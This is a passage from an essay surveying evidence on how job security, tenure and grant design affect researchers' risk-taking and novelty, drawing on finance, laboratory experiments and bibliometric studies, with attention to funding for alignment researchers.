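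Inexperienced analysts are sometimes bold. Using data from 1991 to 2007, Yin and Zhang found in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* that analysts who had fallen behind partway through a contest for status or promotion then made bolder forecasts. The effect was stronger among inexperienced analysts. This fits the idea that people who expect to miss a cutoff should gamble.

Economic forecasters also seem to become bolder with age. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont) finds that older and more established economists made more radical forecasts, and that these were significantly less accurate. This matters to anyone who hopes job security will produce more unusual ideas, because having little to fear may free a forecaster to show off as well as to follow private evidence.

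That result came from a survey in the magazine *Business Week*. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, contradicts it using the bank's own survey, and suggests that a difference in survey method could explain both results. One difference is that the bank doesn't reveal who made which forecast, so a forecast can't help or harm the forecaster's public reputation. If that explains the conflicting results, the conflict is itself a sign that reputation influenced the *Business Week* forecasts.

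### When experienced managers became the insecure ones

Chung lists five other studies that found the opposite pattern by age, with less experienced professionals taking more risk. They include John Graham's 1999 work on investment newsletters and Nicole Boyson's 2010 work on hedge funds. The studies may disagree partly because some measured risk and others measured distance from the crowd. But Chung found that the pattern could also reverse within a single industry.

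Chung's data cover 5,640 managers of American share funds between 1992 and 2014, when the job became much less secure. According to the dissertation's introduction, the yearly probability of termination was 10% in 1992 and 27% in 2013. The main analysis uses a definition of termination meant to exclude managers who changed funds or left on good terms. Under this definition, the yearly probability averaged 7% before 2000 and 14% afterwards.

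The extra scrutiny fell mainly on experienced managers. After 2000, a one-percentage-point fall in a fund's risk-adjusted annual return raised an experienced manager's chance of termination by about 3.3 points and an inexperienced manager's by about 0.6. In the 1990s, inexperienced managers had been more likely to lose their jobs over poor returns, as Chevalier and Ellison had found.

Managers' behaviour changed too after 2000, when the job became less secure. Chung's main measure is tracking error, which is how much a fund's monthly returns vary around those predicted from the market and a few other standard factors. It fell by about 30% on average. Inexperienced managers had lower tracking error than experienced ones before 2000, but afterwards theirs was higher by between 0.23 and 0.43 percentage points, depending on the method, compared with an average of about 1.1. After 2000, their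 holdings also differed more from their benchmark index than experienced managers' holdings did, though Chung found no clear difference between the groups on this measure before then.

This reversal suggests that exposure to dismissal matters more than age. If youth made people cautious, young managers should have remained the cautious group, but older managers became more cautious when the risk of dismissal shifted to them. The rewards for success can't easily explain the change, because investors sent new money to the best funds in both groups at similar rates, before and after 2000. Chung also cites survey research in which Americans become less willing to take risks as they get older. If fund managers are like other people, the young managers of the 1990s were taking less risk than they were naturally inclined to.

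The evidence is still indirect. Chung controlled for managers' decade of birth, but managers were not randomly assigned to face more scrutiny, and the dissertation leaves the cause of the shift open. Two possible causes are competition from index funds and the growing share of money from institutions. Either might have moved experienced managers closer to their benchmarks even if none of them feared for their jobs, for instance because large clients asked for it.

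If the pressure on researchers depends on their risk of losing funding, a well-known alignment researcher who has to renew a grant every year could be under as much pressure as a newcomer. A newcomer with five years of guaranteed funding would be under less pressure than either.

### An experiment with lemonade stands

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by assigning security themselves. Ederer and Manso (2013) did this in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* with 379 people at a Harvard laboratory. Each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing from more than six million combinations of location, price, lemonade colour, sugar content and lemon content.

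In a letter, the stand's previous manager described a recipe that had worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. Players could make small improvements to this recipe, which raised profits only slightly, or they could move the stand. The best location was the school district, but customers there wanted a quite different lemonade (sweet, cheap and pink), so a player who moved there had to make several other changes to earn as much as before. After each period, players saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback, such as a complaint that the lemonade was too sweet.

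Everyone had the same task, and only the pay scheme differed.

| Pay scheme | Share of players who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage in every period | 60% |
| Half of the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 periods only | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if early profits are too low | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

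Players who earned a share of profits from the start mostly worked on the old recipe. They spent half of the first 10 periods away from the business district, compared with 80% for players whose early profits didn't count toward their pay. Among those who earned a share from the start, the more players disliked risk, the less likely they were to find the best strategy.

The fixed wage is the closest thing here to a tenured professor's salary. It did better than paying players for every result, but worse than giving them security first and then rewarding what they had learned. With about 50 players in each of these groups, the 20-point gap between the fixed wage and the best scheme could easily be a few points or nearly 40. Players on a fixed wage explored a lot but not very systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful notes of what they had tried, against 82% of those who would be paid for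 their later profits. However, a tenured researcher who cares about the problem has a reason to keep good notes that someone running a simulated lemonade stand for a flat fee does not.

The threat of an early end cut the share of players who found the best location from 80% to 45%, which removed most of the best scheme's advantage. Promising players money if the game ended early raised the share to 65%, even though the threat remained. People seem more willing to risk losing a position if the loss wouldn't leave them with nothing.

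*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, Jiang and Li, 2025) is a registered repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The repeat was still under way as of the March 2026 update to its registration. The American part covers only the first three pay schemes, so any new evidence on the threat of termination will come from China.

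Even if the result replicated, running a simulated lemonade stand would still be very different from a research career. A session lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average. Ederer and Manso also designed the game so that exploring was the right choice, which may not be true of a neglected research agenda. The rule for ending the game depended only on profits, so nobody judged the players' ability or cared whether their choices looked strange. The experiment is good evidence that a threat of termination discourages exploration, but it doesn't test the fear of being the only one who is wrong.

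### Dismissal laws and patents

Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian found that patenting increased after countries passed laws that made it harder for employers to dismiss people. Their explanation is that such laws let a firm make a believable promise not to punish employees for failed projects. Ederer and Manso cite an early version of this work, along with studies that link patenting to long-term incentives for heads of research and to golden parachutes, which are payments to executives who lose their jobs.

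This evidence comes from real firms and inventions, so it is more relevant than a laboratory game but harder to interpret. Ederer and Manso point out that differences in incentives outside the laboratory may have causes that also affect innovation. A country might strengthen job protection while its industries are already changing, and a firm that can't easily dismiss people may become choosier about whom it hires. A law could also increase the total number of patents without increasing the number of unusual ones, by keeping experienced engineers in place to refine products they already understand.

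### How far alignment resembles finance

Anyone can compare a fund manager's monthly results with an index, but an alignment researcher may produce one substantial result a year, and colleagues may still disagree about its value five years later. Fund managers are probably also less attached to their unusual choices than researchers are to theirs.

However, fund returns are less informative than they look. *An Equilibrium Model of Career Concerns, Investment Horizons, and Mutual Fund Value* (van Binsbergen, Han and colleagues, 2021) starts from the premise that returns vary so much that investors may need years or even decades to recognise a skilled manager. New managers in the model therefore choose short-term investments, which reveal sooner whether they have any skill. Investors send them more money if the results are good, and they can leave the business if not. So many of them compete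 for these investments that the profits become small. In 59 years of American data, new and small funds tended to trade more often, and the funds that traded most added close to no value.

Someone with a six-month research grant has a similar reason to pick a question that will yield a paper within five months. This preference for quick projects distorts research differently from following the crowd, because a quick project may be quite original. But the preference would rule out unconventional work that starts slowly.

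Unclear results could make the pressure to conform either stronger or weaker. By Holmström's logic, evaluators who can't tell a good result from a bad one should change their opinion less after any single failure. But they still have to decide whom to fund, and they may rely more on what they can see, such as whether a plan resembles others that have worked. Fund companies could see monthly returns, yet they still seem to have judged young managers who did badly more harshly if their portfolios were unusual. Grantmakers have much less evidence of performance, but some of them are actively looking for neglected problems.

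## What researchers do before and after tenure

University professors offer a better test than fund managers because they gain job security on a known date. At the end of probation, an American university either grants a professor tenure or lets them go. A professor's field, colleagues and skills are much the same the year before and the year after this decision, so a sudden change in their work is probably related to tenure. Slow changes are harder to interpret because they could also come from aging.

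### Why universities grant tenure

The traditional case for tenure, as the American Association of University Professors and the Association of American Colleges put it in 1940, is that it secures freedom in teaching and research and makes the profession attractive to able people. In 1977 Freeman added an argument about risk, proposing that universities give professors security because research is risky and professors dislike risk. Cater, Lew and Pivato, who recount this argument in *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, object that other employers also hire cautious people for unpredictable work and compensate them without forgiving very poor performance. Manso's model gives a better reason to tolerate failure, because a researcher who can survive an early failure has more reason to try a new method.

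Tenure may also work as a screen, with a probation so hard that people rarely pass it unless they would do research under any contract. A university that has found such people has little need to threaten them with dismissal. If the screen works badly, professors who no longer fear dismissal work less, which is a form of moral hazard. In a 1989 survey that Cater and colleagues cite, 4.7% of tenured professors at American universities with doctoral programmes had published nothing for two years and had no research under way. At institutions without doctoral programmes, the figure was 36.4%.

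Carmichael (1988), in *Incentives in Academics*, attributes tenure to how departments hire. A university administrator can't tell which of two young topologists is better and has to ask the topologists already on the staff. If the university kept only its best people, a professor who recommended a brilliant candidate would risk their own job, and tenure removes that risk. Carmichael (2007), in *The economic justification for academic tenure*, contrasts universities with sports teams, whose managers can judge talent themselves and so don't need to protect ageing players.

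*Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered* (2010), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, replies that ten-year contracts would remove most of the temptation to hire badly, and that departments that hire incompetent people soon lose prestige. Even so, Carmichael's problem exists outside universities. An alignment researcher living on a one-year grant has a conflict of interest when a funder asks them to assess someone applying for the same money. Job security would make it easier to recommend a stronger rival, though not necessarily one who works on something quite different.

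Cater and colleagues argue that the university gains from letting professors slow down. In their model, students prefer to be taught by accomplished researchers, so a discovery made early in a career attracts tuition fees for decades longer than one made shortly before retirement. The university therefore demands a lot of newcomers. It keeps those who succeed, even if they discover nothing more, because their past work still attracts students. If this is right, a fall in output after tenure doesn't mean that the contract has failed.

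The table shows what each account would lead one to expect after tenure.

| Purpose or effect of tenure | Number of papers | Highly cited papers | Unusual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for risky work | Possibly fewer, as more projects fail | More great successes and more failures | More |
| Screen for self-motivated people | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Moral hazard | Fewer | Fewer | Less, if people choose easy projects |
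| Honest hiring (Carmichael) | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Return on past work (Cater and colleagues) | Fewer | Fewer | No prediction |

### Economists have fewer hits after tenure

In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2017) looked for signs of greater risk-taking after tenure among academics who worked in the top 50 American economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. They identified 2,092 people who had won tenure and focused on 980 whose work they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after. They called a paper a "home run" if by 2014 it was among the 10% most cited economics and finance papers of its year, and a "bomb" if it was among the 10% least cited. They divided credit among co-authors, so each author of a two-person home run received half of one.

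The numbers of papers and home runs both peaked around the year of tenure, then fell by about 30% within two years. Much of this early fall may be unrelated to job security, because universities tend to grant tenure after a run of successes that would rarely last under any contract, and candidates try to publish as much as they can before the decision. The later decline is harder to explain this way. Between the second year and the tenth, the number of papers fell by a further 15% and the number of home runs by a further 35%. The share of papers that were home runs fell from about 22% in the tenure year to 16% ten years later. Meanwhile, the number of bombs rose by 35%.

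Brogaard and colleagues found that economists published fewer highly cited papers after tenure and more that were rarely cited. They conclude that tenured economists take less risk, perhaps by choosing easy topics that good journals accept but few people cite. But taking less risk should reduce the number of papers at both extremes, just as taking more should increase it. The pattern looks more like a general decline in the quality of the papers, or in the attention they received, which fits moral hazard better than caution.

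The evidence counts against several less damaging explanations. Academics who won tenure in five, six or seven years each peaked around their own decision, so the peak doesn't just come at a certain age, though age might still explain the slow decline afterwards. If committee work had taken up professors' time, they would presumably have dropped their weakest projects first, and the share of home runs would have risen. Slow recognition of original work doesn't explain the decline either, because Brogaard and colleagues found the same later falls of 15% and 35% among people who had tenure by 1994, whose papers had at least ten years to collect citations. Academics who began at the ten most prestigious universities followed the same pattern.

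Tenured economists didn't seem to branch out either. Once Brogaard and colleagues compared each economist's papers only with that same person's papers from before and after tenure, the later ones were no more likely to have a new co-author or to appear in a new journal or subject area. But the database covered only 30 leading economics and finance journals, so an economist who started writing for biology journals or spent five years on a book would have seemed to slow down.

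### When fewer hits could mean more risk

Brogaard and colleagues remark that "trying to do something innovative and failing looks a lot like shirking". This could be an argument against their own conclusion, because a fall in hits may be a sign that people are taking more risk.

A hypothetical professor publishes ten papers from ten safe projects before tenure, and two of them are home runs. After tenure, the professor starts ten adventurous projects. Three never lead to a paper, three lead to bombs (papers that almost nobody cites), three do moderately well and one is a home run. The professor now has 30% fewer papers, half as many home runs and more bombs. The real economists' output changed in roughly the same way, but in this example the cause is the professor's choice of more adventurous projects.

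Whether this professor has chosen well depends on how good the one home run is. Home runs were fairly common in these departments, at about one paper in five. The measure counts a paper that barely reaches the top 10% the same as one that founds a new field, so it would miss someone who gave up several moderate successes for a small chance of a great one.

If tenured economists were taking more risks, however, the risks were mostly poor ones, at least as measured by citations. Suppose the quality of a professor's papers follows a bell curve, and 22% of them are good enough to be home runs. If the professor switched to projects with the same average quality but 50% more spread, the share would rise to about 30%. For it to fall to 16% despite the wider spread, average quality would have to drop about three times as much as it would need to with the original spread. Citations alone can't distinguish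 a bold professor with bad luck from one who has stopped trying, so one also has to look at what the papers are about.

### What professors in fifteen disciplines worked on

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers the work of 12,611 American professors from five years before tenure to five years after. They worked in 15 disciplines, from biology to sociology, and all won tenure between 2012 and 2015.

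Professors' output rose steeply during probation and peaked in the year before tenure, whether they won tenure six or fourteen years after their PhD. It then fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, but stayed close to its peak in the other ten disciplines, most of which rely on laboratories and large teams. Hardly anyone stopped publishing. Moral hazard therefore doesn't describe professors in general well, though it may apply to some disciplines. A biologist who stopped winning grants would keep the salary but might lose the laboratory, so tenure removes less of the pressure in biology than in mathematics. Theoretical alignment research probably resembles mathematics in this respect.

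Differences in output between researchers shrank as the tenure decision approached, were smallest the year before tenure, and then grew again. One would expect this if a shared deadline makes people with different inclinations behave alike. It is some of the better evidence that insecurity produces conformity, although it concerns how much people publish, not what they publish about.

Tripodi and colleagues define a hit as a paper among the 5% most cited of its year and subfield. After tenure, professors published fewer hits, and hits made up a smaller share of their papers. They also tended to publish their most cited paper before the promotion. Scientists in general, by contrast, are equally likely to publish their most cited paper at any point in their sequence of papers, a pattern Tripodi and colleagues confirmed in random samples of researchers and in government scientists.

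To find out whether professors changed topics, the researchers linked any two papers by the same person that cited a source in common, then used an algorithm to divide each person's papers into clusters, each of which counted as a topic. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds of professors took up at least one new topic and about one third dropped one, but almost nobody abandoned all their old topics. In every discipline, professors published less often on their old topics after tenure, and where total output did not fall, papers on new topics made up the difference.

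The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many researchers take up a new topic in any five years of their careers. The topic may also be new only to the professor, so an alignment researcher who gave up a theory of their own to join the many people working on sparse coding would count as having explored a new topic.

The study therefore also compares papers with the rest of science. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, it compares how often scientists cite the two together with how often they would if all citations were shuffled at random. Scientists often cite two physics journals together, for example, but rarely cite a physics journal with a nursing journal. If a paper's pairs are ranked from rarest to most common, the paper counts as novel when the pair one tenth of the way up the list occurs less often than it would by chance.

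By this measure, professors' work became more novel after tenure, on old topics as well as new ones. A second measure, which compares papers only with others from the same year and subfield, gave the same result, so a general trend in science doesn't explain it. But the change was small. When Tripodi and colleagues compared each professor only with themselves and allowed for subfield, a paper written after tenure was 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel. When they allowed for the journal instead, the difference was 0.7 points. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), a summary from the business school where several of the researchers work, says professors "almost always" published their most novel paper after tenure, but the study found only a tendency to do so.

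Novelty also rose without a sharp break at tenure. If people had wanted to do unusual work for years and held back until they had job security, one might expect a jump. Papers take a few years to write and publish, so a jump in the unusual work people started could appear as a gradual rise in what they published. But novelty would also rise gradually if tenure had no effect and people changed slowly over their careers.

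Tripodi and colleagues looked at people with similar American PhDs who had not won tenure by the end of the study period, who had moved to Britain, Germany or France, or who worked for government bodies such as national laboratories. They also compared tenure-track staff at two large universities with colleagues who were not eligible for tenure. None of these comparison groups showed the sudden change in output. This is good evidence that the tenure system affects how much people publish and when, but the comparisons don't cover novelty, which matters more here. People who enter the American tenure track also differ from those who don't.

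Tripodi and colleagues accept that their design can't show that tenure caused the changes. In the interview with Kellogg Insight, Tripodi still recommends "a certain degree of security" to anyone who wants innovation. A difference of one or two papers in a hundred is weak evidence for this advice, though the advice may be good.

### Why novelty and citations can disagree

Hits became rarer while novelty rose, and researchers' moves to new topics could explain both. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues, including two members of the tenure study's team, reported in 2025 that the further a paper departs from its author's earlier work, the less impact it tends to have, a pattern they call the pivot penalty. Someone new to a topic may know less than the specialists and have no reputation among the people who would cite the paper. *Evaluation 1 of “Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and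 Technology”* (2025), an anonymous review, praises the data but suggests that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences may account for part of the penalty, and that the benefits of pivoting are under-explored.

Novelty scores depend on what went into a paper, while citation counts depend on how other people later used it. If unusual work attracts fewer readers on average, a professor who takes more risk can produce work that is more novel but less cited. The fall in hits would then be a result of exploration.

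The tenure study's results cast doubt on this explanation. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic were more likely to be hits than papers that continued an old one. The old topics had produced hits at the highest rate before tenure, but that rate fell substantially afterwards, so the decline was worst in papers that continued an old topic. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the old topics were running out of good questions. Professors may also have started a new topic only when they had found something promising, in which case those who switch merely because tenure makes it safe might do less well.

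Neither kind of score measures unconventional research very well. Steven Byrnes has worked for years on the brain's social instincts, so another paper on them would not count as a pivot, even though hardly anyone else studies the problem. The paper might score as novel because it cited neuroscience and machine learning together. But an unconventional new theory of what it means for a machine to have a goal might not score as novel if it cited only mathematics journals that people often cite together.

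### Age and new ideas

The gradual rise in novelty may come with age. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, James Evans and Lingfei Wu published a study of 12.5 million scientists in *Science* in May 2026. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, their papers tended to make more new combinations of older work as the scientists' careers went on. Few of these scientists can have been on the American tenure track, so something other than tenure must explain most of the increase. Wu says this is because "as you age, you know more things" and so have more to combine.

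Cui and colleagues also found that researchers' papers become less "disruptive" as the researchers age, meaning that later papers are less likely to cite them without also citing the older work they drew on. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the interpretation of this result as a decline in innovation. A paper can score as disruptive on the basis of only three later papers. In Cui and colleagues' data, the countries with the largest share of disruptive papers are Iraq, at 57.5%, and Nigeria, at 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras conclude that the result on age shows only that younger researchers have different referencing habits. They do not criticize the result on novelty, but the novelty measure also relies on references.

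In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) searched 20 million biomedical articles for words and phrases that became common, such as "polymerase chain reaction", a method of copying DNA, and worked out when each first appeared. They counted an article as trying a new idea if it used such a term soon after it first appeared. Younger researchers' articles were more likely to do so. Scientists are most open to new ideas in the first 10 to 15 years after they begin to publish, according to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015), although BioEd Online reports that the very newest scientists are an exception.

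Most professors in the tenure study won tenure between 6 and 14 years after their PhD, so they may have been becoming less inclined to try new ideas at about the time tenure made it safer. Ageing could then cancel out a real benefit of job security in a comparison of the same people before and after tenure. For combinations of older work, ageing would have the opposite effect and make tenure look more useful than it is.

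The result on young scientists also makes it hard to believe that insecurity scares newcomers away from everything new. But using a new idea early isn't quite the same as doing unconventional research. Packalen and Bhattacharya could count only ideas that later caught on, so they would have missed a researcher who spent ten years on one that never did. BioEd Online notes that the method measures willingness to take up ideas that others may have proposed, not creativity. Some of these young scientists may have been bold, while others may just have noticed early where their field was going.

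Cui and colleagues used a change in American law to study the effect of longer careers. Steimer (2026) explains in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that from 1994 universities could no longer force professors to retire at 70. This gave the oldest tenured staff even more security. American scientists then began to cite older literature than British scientists did. Larrègue and Gingras note that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years, and that the study did not directly measure whether American scientists had become older. The study is weak evidence about retirement, and even weaker evidence about how job security affects a 40-year-old researcher.

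*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), which covers 49 million publications by 3 million scientists, finds that those who kept moving between fields stayed innovative throughout their careers, while specialists became less so with age. A funder might take this as a reason to give researchers enough security to change fields, despite the pivot penalty. However, the scientists who kept moving may have been unusually curious to begin with, and someone who moves only because a grant makes it possible may not benefit as much.

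### Who is left by the time protection arrives

Everyone in the two main tenure studies had already passed probation. If researchers who prefer unusual projects tend to fail probation or leave before it ends, tenure mainly protects those least inclined to pursue such projects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 new assistant professors prefer unusual projects. Such projects take longer and win fewer citations, so 30% of these people get tenure, compared with 60% of the other 70. That leaves 9 tenured professors who prefer unusual projects and 42 who don't, so the share who prefer them has fallen from 30% to about 18%. About six of the 42 would have to switch to unusual projects after tenure to restore the original share. A researcher who studied only the 51 tenured professors would see those six become more adventurous and might count this as a gain, although the share would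 only have returned to what it was among the original 100.

This kind of selection may begin before a research career does. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who want to change discipline are at a disadvantage in PhD admissions. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to reduce the disadvantage by about three quarters. Admissions committees may have had good reason to favor other applicants, because the switchers who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact. If committees had held switchers to too high a standard, one would expect those who got in to do better than their classmates. But if changing field lowers a person's citations, citations are a poor way to judge whether the committees were right.

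Probation could also change the researchers who stay. Someone who spends six years choosing projects that can be finished before the tenure decision becomes good at finding them, and builds a reputation and perhaps a laboratory around the results. The finding that almost nobody abandons all their old topics after tenure fits this account, but researchers may also keep their topics simply because they like them.

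Much of a researcher's taste seems to form before the tenure track. Cui and colleagues found that the paper a scientist cited most often had typically appeared two years before the scientist's own first publication. "You stick to a certain kind of idea or taste," Wu told Pittwire. The team also examined research groups and compared early drafts with published versions, and found that older scientists push younger ones to cite older work, both as heads of laboratories and as reviewers. If tastes form this early, giving doctoral students more freedom would probably preserve more unusual tastes than shortening probation would.

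Working with a senior researcher can sometimes give junior researchers more security. Packalen and Bhattacharya found that teams with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to try newer ideas. In biomedicine, this author order usually means that a student or postdoc did most of the work in an established scientist's laboratory. The senior scientist may have contributed judgement, equipment, or an income that let the junior one keep working after a failed experiment, but authorship doesn't show which of these mattered.

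## Whether longer or freer grants can do the work of tenure

Most researchers outside universities will never have tenure, and those inside usually wait years for it. Funders could offer something similar sooner by making grants longer or attaching fewer conditions to them. Whether this would work depends on whether tenure is useful because of the guaranteed time, the freedom from reviewers or the permanent job itself. Most grants change more than one of these at once.

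### A funder that tolerates early failure

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised Capecchi to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi worked almost entirely on the third. It succeeded within four years, and the reviewers of the next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Capecchi later wrote that the NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

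Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and suspect that few scientists would take such a gamble. They compared NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit whose terms closely match those that encourage exploration in Manso's model.

| | Howard Hughes investigator | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually five years, but three for assistant professors and seven for full professors | Three to five years |
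| Purpose of the money | Supports a person, who may change topic | Supports a project planned in advance |
| First review | Lenient | Like any other |
| Evidence for renewal | Five papers, a short plan and an oral defence before eminent scientists | A detailed application with a full list of achievements |
| After a refusal | Two more years of funding | Funding ends |

The first review was lenient in practice as well as on paper. About 15% of investigators lost their support, and how much they had published made no clear difference. At the second review, 28% of the remaining investigators lost theirs, and publications mattered a good deal. A new investigator therefore had about a 60% chance of passing both reviews. With five-year terms, passing both would mean 15 years of support.

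Azoulay and colleagues had no list of scientists the institute had narrowly rejected, so they compared the 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants. The researchers used each scientist's earlier papers, funding, field and other characteristics to estimate the chance that the institute would appoint them, then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled investigators. A winner with an estimated chance of 50% counted nine times as much as one with a chance of 10%. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, and compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

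By the study's preferred estimate, an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the 5% most cited of their year by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 97%. Investigators also published more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before. This increase in both hits and flops looks like greater risk-taking, whereas the tenured economists had fewer hits and more failures.

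However, the investigators published more papers of every kind. They had 31% more flops by one of the study's methods, but also 26% more papers overall, so the share of papers that flopped barely rose. The number of great successes clearly grew faster than total output, while the number of failures grew at about the same rate as output. Better work could explain this pattern as easily as bolder work could.

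Investigators also changed direction somewhat more than prize winners did. After their appointment, 8.5% of the subject keywords on their papers had already appeared on their earlier papers, compared with 10.4% for prize winners. Their keywords were also about 3% newer, or roughly seven months given an average keyword age of 23 years. As in the tenure studies, though, a topic that is new to an investigator may already be popular.

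The two groups published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who judged the programme at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit. Azoulay and colleagues interviewed eight current and former investigators, and some said they had waited until their first renewal before branching out, so a promise of five years' funding from a funder known for leniency was apparently not enough to make them feel safe.

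### Whether the institute changed its scientists or chose unusual ones

Before their appointments, the investigators had an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1%, while the prize winners had 3.7. Nintil, a blog on how to organise science, doubts that any statistical adjustment can make up for such a difference. The most successful investigator had 73 of these papers before appointment and the most successful prize winner had 27, even though there were five times as many prize winners. Dropping the four investigators with the most exceptional records partly answers this objection.

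A harder problem is that the institute's judges read each finalist's research plans, which don't appear in publication records, so they could have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that the groups' earlier papers were about equally novel and that universities nominated the candidates, so bold scientists couldn't simply apply. But if a scientist had published conventional papers and was about to try something else, the judges would see that in the research plan, and a comparison of earlier papers would miss it.

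The investigators also had more money, and per dollar of funding they published no more papers than NIH grantees. Azoulay and colleagues think the extra money is less likely to explain their results on changes of topic, which don't depend on how many papers a scientist publishes. It might still have helped the investigators change topics, because a well-funded laboratory can start a new line of work without closing an old one.

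Grant length may account for a fairly small part of the difference. According to Nintil, fewer than a tenth of NIH's standard grants now run for three years or less, and most run for about five, while the institute now appoints people for seven. Renewal rates differ much more. Nintil puts them above 80% for the institute and at about 30% for NIH grants that come up for renewal, and reports that the institute's investigators typically keep their support for 16 years. A researcher choosing a slow project would probably care more about those 16 years than about the length of the current term.

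NIH reviewers seem to be harder on risky work. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 periods of NIH grant funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth. The riskiest grants were renewed less often on every measure. The gap was 9.5 percentage points when risk was defined by extreme results, good or bad, 11.1 points on a version of the disruption measure, 6.9 points for scientists who had moved furthest from their own earlier work, and 4.0 points for those whose topics differed most from what others were studying.

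The last of these is the closest to a penalty for unconventional research, and it is the smallest, at about a tenth of the usual renewal rate. The penalty for risk was larger for inexperienced investigators, as Holmström's model would suggest. Novel work, however, was more likely to win renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured a grant's risk from the papers it produced, so some of the penalty may reflect reviewers' justified disappointment with poor results. They still suspect the penalty is too large, partly because the risky grants that were renewed led to papers that patents cited more often.

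There is also a case for ending grants early. Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly stopping those that show no promise. The model assumes that the funder's policy doesn't affect which projects researchers propose, but researchers who expect an early cut may never propose slow projects.

### What professors would do with a longer grant

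Ideally, a study would give similar researchers grants of randomly chosen lengths, to separate the effect of length from the effects of prestige, feedback and a funder's choice of people. This would be very expensive, so in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) instead surveyed professors about hypothetical grants. Their sample was 4,175 professors at about 150 major American research institutions, in fields from engineering to the humanities. Of these, 59% had tenure, 22% were on the tenure track but did not yet have tenure, and 20% were not on the tenure track.

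Each professor imagined receiving one grant that they could spend on any research. Chance determined its length, from 2 to 10 years, and its value, from $100,000 to $2 million. The professors then chose the two most important changes that the grant would let them make from a list of five:

- pursue riskier projects
- increase speed
- pursue projects less related to their current work
- increase the size of ongoing projects
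- increase accuracy or reliability

Fifty-three percent of professors selected riskier projects. Doubling the length of the grant raised that share by an estimated 0.8 percentage points on average, which is well within the range of chance.

This average combines different effects for professors with and without tenure. Myers and Tham report that the effect of length on risk was roughly 10 percentage points larger for tenured professors for each log-point increase in length (multiplying it by about 2.7), or about 7 points for each doubling. In one version of their analysis, doubling the length made tenured professors 2.9 points more likely to choose riskier projects and untenured professors 3.6 points less likely. More than half of the difference comes from untenured professors becoming less interested in risk, which is hard to explain and may be partly chance.

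Even among tenured professors, the effect is modest. With an average grant, an estimated 59% of tenured professors would choose riskier projects, compared with 47% of untenured professors. This gap is larger than the change produced by doubling the grant. Myers and Tham also considered an NIH programme whose grants are about 30% longer and 15% smaller than the standard ones. They estimate that switching to such a grant would change the share of professors choosing any one of the five strategies by about one percentage point.

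Longer grants did reduce the emphasis on speed. For each doubling in length, the share of professors who wanted to work faster fell by about 4 percentage points, and this effect did not clearly depend on tenure. This might help unusual projects that start slowly, even if professors became no more willing to take risks. But longer grants did not make professors significantly more likely to choose work unrelated to their current projects, which is a closer measure of changing problems than choosing "riskier" work. Larger grants seemed, if anything, to discourage unrelated work, and professors tended to use them to expand their existing work.

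In a second experiment, Myers and Tham asked professors how much money they would give up for a longer grant. An imaginary donor offered a grant of 2 to 5 years, and the professors said how large a grant of 6 to 10 years would have to be to be equally attractive. On average, they considered $607,000 over 8 years as good as $782,000 over 3.5 years. Myers and Tham estimate that a typical professor would give up only about $50,000, or about 7% of the grant, for each extra year.

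Professors may care little about the length of one grant because they have other income. The average respondent earned about $157,000 a year, of which only $25,000 came from grants, and already had $431,000 of guaranteed research funding for the next five years. An extra year on a grant mainly gives such a person more time to spend the same research budget.

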